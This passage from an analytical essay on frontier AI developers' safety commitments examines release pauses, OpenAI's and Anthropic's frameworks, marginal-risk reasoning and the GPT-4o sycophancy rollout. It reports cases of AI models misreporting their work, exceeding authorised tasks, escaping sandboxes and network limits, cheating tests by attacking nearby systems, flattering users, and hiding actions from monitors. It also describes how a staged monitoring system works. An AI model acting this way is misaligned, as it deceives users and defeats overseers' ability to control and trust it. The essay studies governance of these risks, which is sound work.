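| Biological and chemical weapons | Give meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to make a known weapon | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process of making a biological weapon without human help |
| Cyberattack | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the search for useful security flaws and the attacks that exploit them | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
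| AI self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automate AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, the commitment also applies during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025, it had no model with Critical capability and expected to update the framework before it had one.

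OpenAI's framework does not put a number on "sufficiently minimize". Staff might argue that a model meets the standard because it refuses harmful requests even when users try to trick it, because monitors would catch misuse in time, or because only trustworthy people will have access. If a disaster happened anyway, OpenAI would not necessarily have broken its commitment. The company has to reach a level of protection that it judges sufficient, which is a weaker duty than keeping the rate of harm below a limit.

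### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its safety framework required them for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's tests had clearly ruled this out for earlier models but could not for Opus 4. The company decided that this doubt was enough to require the safeguards, although it had not established that Opus 4 could give such help. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests had left the same doubt about weapons.

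Anthropic added filters that check conversations as they happen and block help with such weapons, and it tightened security around the model's weights. It had started work on the filters before the launch, so it could meet its own standard without a long delay. The filters needed extra computing and wrongly refused some questions. In Anthropic's earlier tests, a research version used 23.7% more computing and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, though the figures for Opus 4 may differ.

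Of the three cases, Opus 4 best supports this position, because Anthropic acted on a doubt without waiting for proof. However, Anthropic changed the standard about a week before the launch, revising its framework so that the required security no longer had to stop certain insiders from stealing the weights. The change may have been sensible, but a company under launch pressure could just as easily make an unjustified one.

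### GPT-6 Astra

After testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

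OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, mainly because of the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra played no part. The pause covered reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August.

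The new monitoring works in stages:

1. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step.
2. If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's reasoning and actions.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern.
4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. Otherwise they are expected to pause the work.

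OpenAI's estimate of a roughly 20% overhead covers only the computing that runs the monitored models, and the figure varies widely between tasks.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a well-protected web browser and run commands on the host computer. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the system. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk and began releasing the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

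The decision delayed OpenAI by several weeks and cost it a large sum, which it has not published. The company referred to "great cost and delays" in its research. It also warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI kept its own rule. The framework requires a halt until the company has specified safeguards for a Critical model, yet smaller-scale work on Astra continued under the stricter controls. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet rated Astra Critical in August and was setting out the necessary controls as it went. But there was no published Critical standard to check those controls against. Because OpenAI chose the safeguards and found them sufficient within the same few weeks, an outsider cannot tell whether Astra met a demanding standard or the company settled on one that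 Astra could meet.

In published tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters may have stopped the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse. Whether that failure rate is acceptable in a model this dangerous depends on how good those filters are.

### The missing rewrite

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework that it promised in August, when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the work was under way. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, is a separate document about legal compliance. Constantin reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the Preparedness Framework in July.

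OpenAI has published some of its new practices elsewhere. In September, it called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues reinforcement learning on a frontier model, and said it was working on a framework to codify this. In November, it said that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. These steps may well be stricter than the old ones, but OpenAI has released two models with a Critical rating, Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, without publishing a general standard for what makes such a release acceptable.

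### GPT-6.1 Astra and the second pause

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests, the model misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking, and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe.

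This failure was measured, and it resembles the one in the invented example. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model was also better at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing one. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and described a trade-off between persistence and staying within permitted limits.

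OpenAI gave up a planned launch around ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, but kept the underlying model for future versions. Engadget reported that the company would look for the cause of the problem and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. There is no public figure for the lost revenue.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a company can delay a valuable model over a fault well short of catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that a fixed safety standard can stop a release, because OpenAI has not published the standard the model missed. Nobody outside the company can check whether an earlier model would have met it, or whether the next model passes because it is safer or because the standard was loosened.

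A second training pause, at about the same time, involved a different model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that on 20 September an agent in training, which should have been offline, got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

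During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the internet. Advocates of a hold can fairly point out that the company looked for these flaws because it had paused, and that it repaired them before it resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

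### When the tests are wrong

A release limit protects people only if tests can show which systems exceed it. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated its original test environment. GPT-6 Astra never did, so it would have had a perfect score if its release had depended on OpenAI's test alone. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra was *more* likely than Sol to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) without authorisation, as Mint reported.

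In the invented example, whether the company may release its agent depends on how strict the standard is. Suppose unauthorised acts must occur in fewer than 1 in 50,000 tasks. With Fixes A and B the rate is 1 in 20,000, so the agent fails. It passes only if the company adds Fix C, which lowers the rate to 1 in 200,000. The company must therefore spend $47m on all three fixes or not release the agent.

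If a rule sets a limit on unauthorised acts but doesn't specify the test, developers can largely decide how strict the rule is. If the company skips Fix C and runs 10,000 test tasks, it has a 61% chance of seeing no unauthorised acts, even though the agent commits them at two and a half times the limit. To be 95% confident of catching an agent that is exactly at the limit, the company would have to run about 150,000 tasks and fail the agent for a single unauthorised act. But then an agent with all three fixes would also fail about 53% of the time. A test of 600,000 tasks that allows up to six unauthorised acts would pass the fully repaired agent about 97% of the time and an agent at the limit less than 5% of the time.

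The limit must also apply to the worst danger. With Fix C the agent would satisfy the rule, but Fix C costs $40m, prevents only $0.9m of ordinary harm a year, and does nothing about the possible $20bn disaster. If Fix B cut the yearly chance of that disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, it is still 1 in 2,000 after Fix C, which is an expected loss of $10m a year.

### Who sets the line

Developers can change the limits they set for themselves. Anthropic once committed to pausing training if a model's abilities outgrew its safeguards, and has since changed that policy. Developers can also disagree about whether a pause is necessary. In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests.

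A regulator could set the limits, but it would still have to consider cost. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would cost the company in the example $7m, and a limit of 1 in 50,000 would cost $47m. To choose sensibly between them, the regulator would have to ask what the extra $40m buys. A set standard therefore still requires someone to weigh costs and harms, but they do it when setting the limit, and the developer is not allowed to reopen the question when a launch is near. This matters because the pressure to underestimate a risk is greatest just before a launch.

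### What waiting costs other people

Delay also affects people who would have benefited from the system. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate efforts by agencies and businesses to fix security flaws. Those flaws stay open to attackers in the meantime.

According to CNA, OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated as high severity. The model also helped develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. If OpenAI had kept the model to itself and not used it, defenders would have had to find these flaws some other way. Releasing it only to vetted customers gave defenders much of the benefit without offering the model to everyone,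 including criminals.

Restricted access works less well for a general office agent, whose benefits are spread over many ordinary customers. Suppose the agent in the example is worth $100m a year to its customers beyond what they pay. Holding it back for three months costs them $25m. The delay would be worth that loss if the company used the time to remove a 1-in-800 chance of the $20bn disaster, but not if it only prevented a few hundred more unauthorised acts at $2,000 each.

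## Match the effort to what competing developers do

If a company delays its agent's release for three months, its customers can use a rival's agent in the meantime, and that agent may be more dangerous. The fifth position therefore measures a developer's duty by marginal risk, the risk its own system adds, so the developer owes less effort when its competitors are careless and more when they are careful.

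### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), makes the fullest case for this position. It argues that the total risk of catastrophe depends on several developers. If one paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit, so pausing alone could make the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

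The argument holds only if rivals carry on when the careful developer stops, their systems are at least as dangerous as the one it withholds, and the careful developer can do some good as a leader in the field that it could not do if it fell behind.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defends the last of these with what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but concedes that it works to some extent for others and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is then encouraging two races, one towards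 better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a poor trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate.

### From a promise to pause to version 3.4

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels". This commitment generally did not depend on what rivals did.

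The promise had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly. From 2024, a footnote extended the exceptions to ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

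Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change:

- The thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
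- Governments had acted slowly, and political attention had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
- One company might be unable to build the safeguards that the most dangerous models would need. The research organisation RAND had described its highest security standard, designed to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the future safeguards loosely, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

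The same announcement contains some evidence against the change. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop the weapons filters it used for Claude Opus 4. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and that some companies later built similar filters. A firm commitment by one developer seems to have led others to strengthen their safety practices, at least when the burden was modest.

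Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. According to its version history, in the April update it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. The July update, version 3.4, appears to be the latest as of early December.

### What Anthropic still owes

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

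| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its current ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, which will probably require much stronger security |
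| A widely trusted AI system sabotages the work it is given | Report on the system's abilities, its behaviour and the company's monitoring | Make a strong argument that sabotage will not greatly raise the odds of a later catastrophe |
| AI automates AI research | Complete projects on security, record-keeping and testing, and publish the findings with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

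The two columns nearly match for the first danger, because Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. They differ most for the last danger, where Anthropic promises to do certain work but does not guarantee that the result will be safe enough.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for this work. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them merely because it cannot meet them. One goal was to find ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by Anthropic's own assessment, it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

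Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must analyse the absolute risk that remains after mitigation for each main threat. Anthropic must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk because of rivals' models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. This is a claim about absolute risk and does not depend on what other developers do.

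Anthropic may find that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its own share of that risk is small. If so, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

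The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve it. These checks make the marginal-risk argument harder to use casually, but they do not set any level of risk at which the board or the trust must refuse approval.

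### The three scenarios in Appendix A

The policy's first appendix contains the commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if overall AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research.

- *Anthropic is ahead.* It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
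- *Competitors have strong safety measures.* Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
- *One competitor has a better safeguard.* The safeguard would significantly reduce one of the main risks, and Anthropic could add it at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but does not have to delay.

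Anthropic's commitment to delay does not apply if several companies have highly capable models and one of them is careless, even if all the others have excellent safeguards. Anthropic would not be far enough ahead for the first scenario, and the second requires *all* the relevant competitors to be careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it has not promised to.

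The definition of "highly capable" may soon matter. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the increase due to AI itself. The policy uses a different measure, comparing progress across all abilities with the pace before AI contributed much to research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article, relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November. If that part concerns automated research, the first two scenarios could begin to apply.

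### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a narrower clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for that danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet these conditions:

- It judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
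- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

If OpenAI cannot confirm that a rival has been careless, it keeps its safeguards as they are, but Anthropic has no duty to delay if it cannot establish that it is well ahead or that its rivals are all careful. OpenAI's rule is safer when information about rivals is poor, as it usually is. However, OpenAI makes every judgement itself, and the requirement to be more protective than a rival demands little when that rival has almost no safeguards.

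### The charge of broken promises

Mowshowitz has accused Anthropic of breaking its promises, and in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* he also relays complaints from Nathan Calvin of Encode. Calvin says that version 3 abandons the company's commitments to slow or stop unilaterally when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also objects that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. This matters because SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes for the purposes of the Act.

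Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. He accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if rivals did not. He also thought that some old requirements had distorted its safety work.

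Karnofsky is right that the old policy had an escape clause, but Anthropic did not use it. The footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, in a way that endangered the world. In February, Anthropic dropped the general promise because it expected this to happen, though it said it had not happened yet. Anyone who had relied on the promise had reason to feel let down, but announcing the change early was more honest than keeping the promise until a launch depended on it and then bending the assessment to find that the new model complied.

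Amodei answered Calvin by listing costly decisions Anthropic had made, including supporting SB 53 and delaying a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost the company a lot, but he thinks other considerations forced several of them. They are evidence that Anthropic sometimes does more than it must, though a promise matters most when a company would rather not keep it.

### Does a rival's carelessness lower the duty?

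Suppose a rival in the invented example already sells an agent that exceeds its permissions in 1 of every 5,000 tasks. Fix A brings the company's agent to the same rate, so Fix A is enough under the fifth position. If the company instead delayed its agent's release to add Fix B, and customers gave all ten million tasks to the rival, outsiders would still lose $4m a year.

That result assumes the rival would otherwise have received all of the tasks. If the rival would have received only half of them, and people would have done the rest safely by hand, outsiders would lose $2m without the company's agent and $4m with it. The release would add $2m of harm even though the two agents are equally safe. A developer that relies on marginal risk therefore needs evidence about what its customers would otherwise do, as well as a comparison of error rates.

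The rival's carelessness matters much more to whether the company should delay release than to whether it should make the fix. Once the company's agent is in use, Fix B cuts the agent's harm from $4m to $1m a year, whatever the rival does. If a delay would only send customers to an equally dangerous product, the company has a reason to release with Fix A and add Fix B as soon as it is ready, but no reason to abandon Fix B unless it costs too much by some other test.

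Marginal risk is a better argument for this position when the danger is misuse, such as weapons and cyberattacks, than when it is agents that exceed their permissions. A criminal whom one model refuses can try another, so a filter prevents few attacks if a model without one is easy to get and just as useful to the attacker. But an agent's own errors do not move to a competitor's product when the company corrects them.

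Another objection is that matching competitors' effort is unfair to the people a developer harms. A driver who speeds on a road full of speeding cars adds little to the total danger, but still owes something to the person he hits. Likewise, a company owes something to a stranger whose records its agent destroys, even if its competitors are no more careful. Under negligence law, too, industry custom does not by itself determine what a company owes.

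### Who judges what rivals do?

A developer usually knows its competitors' safeguards only from what they publish. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies, and will have to use its best judgement. It also has a commercial interest in the answer. A company that wants to launch can easily persuade itself that a rival is close behind and careless, and the rival can reach the same conclusion about that company.

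Approval by the board and the trust makes this judgement somewhat more independent of the launch team, but both bodies belong to the company and will depend largely on information from its staff. A regulator or an auditor with access to several developers could make the comparison much better. Anthropic says that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

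### Could every company descend together?

A duty to match competitors sets no minimum of its own. Suppose the rival in the example removes Fix A to save money, and the company does the same. Both agents are back at 1 in 2,000, and both companies still meet the duty because neither agent is worse than the other. If each agent handles ten million tasks a year, the companies have saved $2m between them, and the yearly harm to outsiders has risen from $8m to $20m.

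OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the careless developer slows such a decline but cannot stop it, because a standard set just above the worst developer's falls whenever that developer gets worse. Anthropic's plans are a better defence because they do not refer to rivals, although Anthropic can revise them. The duty to report absolute risk also helps, because readers could see total harm growing even while each company's share looked small.

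The same reasoning can also keep standards high. If every developer adopted Appendix A and all of them were careful, each would have to stay as careful as the others or delay. That situation is hard to reach because the second scenario does not require any company to go first.

### Slowing down alone

Anthropic tested part of its own argument in late 2026 by postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, gives a model its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. Amodei, who announced the delay on 30 November, said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January (WPXI).

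Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

The pause was only partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the lost time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that Anthropic released the models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blog also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when training begins. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had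 already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Amodei called six weeks substantial in a field where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the company risked losing half of it. According to Tech Trenches, he has also said that holding back Mythos from February to June probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. Investors did not seem alarmed by the latest delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that a major index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

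OpenAI's training pauses earlier in the year also show that a leading developer can stop some of its work for weeks, without waiting for its rivals, and remain a leading developer. That weakens the claim that competition makes any unilateral delay futile. But the pauses did not test whether long delays are futile, and long delays are the kind that matters if safety problems take years to solve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development.

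### Slowing down together

In September, Amodei had made a broader appeal. His first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He proposed three steps: companies would give independent evaluators access like an employee's, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

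Other chief executives responded within days. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

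By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a voluntary White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry. The United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities (UA.News).

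Altman's pledge on evaluators is the best evidence that one company's example can influence another. But the pledge concerns access, and a company gives up far less by granting access than by taking more time. As of early December, there were no reports of leading developers agreeing to delay training together or to meet a common safety standard before release. Such an agreement might violate competition law if the companies made it without government approval.

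Amodei now thinks only legislation can secure wide compliance. Under his proposal, companies would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block training or release if the danger was unacceptable (Mathur). He also wants every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety work.

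An American law of this kind would answer much of the argument about careless rivals, because a company that slowed down would know that its domestic competitors had to do the same. The law would not bind Chinese developers, however. Amodei estimates that the American lead over them is no more than six to 12 months in most cases, which limits how long the United States could slow down before the same argument applied to China. Lifland concludes that American developers should pause AI research as soon as possible while their government seeks an international agreement, and resume slowly only if China refuses one. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful systems first.

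## What a developer counts as knowing, and when the duty begins

The five positions mostly describe what a developer owes once it knows of a shortfall and is about to release a system. But a developer can avoid learning of a shortfall by not running a test, and its system can harm outsiders before anyone plans a release. These problems are linked because the tests that reveal the most about a dangerous model can themselves be dangerous.

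### What it means to know

A developer has actual knowledge of a shortfall if people who work there know about it. It has constructive knowledge if they don't know but a reasonable developer would have found out, in which case the law treats the developer as though it had known. Deliberate ignorance means that people suspect a shortfall and take care not to confirm it.

American courts often treat deliberate ignorance as equivalent to actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids learning it. A developer that never thought of a risk would not meet this test, but one that cancelled a study because the early results looked bad probably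 would.

The choice of knowledge standard determines who bears the risk of a developer's ignorance. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* describes a California bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots unless the chatbots were safe for them. Until 2027, the restriction would have applied only when a company actually knew that a user was a child. After that, the company would have had to reasonably determine that a user was not a child, so it could no longer have avoided the restriction by not asking. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025.

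A company's knowledge is also spread among its staff. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew, but other courts have been wary of this approach. The question matters for AI developers because one team may see a warning that another team needs.

Actual knowledge helps a claimant most, because it can support punitive damages as well as a finding of negligence. Florida, for example, alleges that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, and that it suppressed internal safety warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*).

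### Does the duty reward not testing?

If only actual knowledge counts, a developer can save money by not testing. Suppose the company in the invented example has not yet tested its agent. It thinks there is a 1-in-10 chance that the agent exceeds its permissions in 1 of every 2,000 tasks, and otherwise expects almost no unauthorised acts. If it tests the agent and finds the fault, it may have to pay $1m for Fix A, whereas it owes nothing if it does not test, even though outsiders may lose $10m a year.

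A duty to test removes this advantage by making the failure to look a breach in its own right. Reasonable care already implies such a duty, and the Hand formula gives a rough limit on what the company must spend:

1. Without a test, the company does not owe Fix A, because a 1-in-10 chance of preventing $6m of harm is worth $0.6m and the fix costs $1m.
2. If a test revealed the fault, the company would make a fix worth $5m more than it costs. A 1-in-10 chance of this is worth $0.5m.
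3. A test of 6,000 tasks would reveal the fault about 95% of the time, so it is worth about $475,000. The company owes the test if it can run each task for less than about $79.

ALARP gives the company a stronger reason to test. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company would owe Fix A if it did not test, because $1m is less than three times $0.6m. A test would have about a 90% chance of showing no unauthorised acts, which would let the company skip the fix. The test would therefore be worth up to about $0.9m to the company, even if no rule required one. A duty to hold the release has a similar effect, because a developer with no test results cannot show that its system meets the standard.

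One objection is that no developer can test for everything, so a bare duty to test gives little guidance. A workable version would require the developer to list the foreseeable risks, test the serious ones and explain why it left any out. A court could later use the list to see whether the developer had overlooked a risk or had considered it and decided not to test for it.

### The GPT-4o update

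In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to its GPT-4o model in several ways but still released it with a serious fault, sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health. The model powered ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

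OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the company had mixed evidence:

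- Its automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- A small number of users tried the update in a live comparison and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
- None of the tests that OpenAI ran before deployment measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it.

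OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to withhold the update. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The users' approval was weak evidence that the update was safe, because people often like flattery. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The live comparison could have looked good because the model was sycophantic, so it gave OpenAI little reason to dismiss the testers' doubts.

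The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the faulty update for up to five days.

On this account, OpenAI did not have actual knowledge that the update was sycophantic, though some of its staff knew that something seemed wrong. There is a stronger case that it had constructive knowledge, because it had identified the behaviour as undesirable, discussed the risk and heard a warning from the people whose job was to notice such problems. It was adding sycophancy tests to its review within days of the rollback, which suggests it could have added them earlier. Nothing in the account suggests deliberate ignorance.

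However, the account is OpenAI's own, and hindsight makes a vague comment look like a clear warning. Testers may say that many updates feel slightly off. An outsider would need to know how often testers had said the same about harmless updates to judge how much weight the comment deserved.

OpenAI's most important change was to count an expert's impression as knowledge of a problem. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when that impression is the only evidence and the measurements look good. It also planned an early trial with volunteers and said it would explain known limitations when it announces an update.

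### A harm before any release

The Hugging Face attack began in a test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 to learn how dangerous its models were. The test used ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws.

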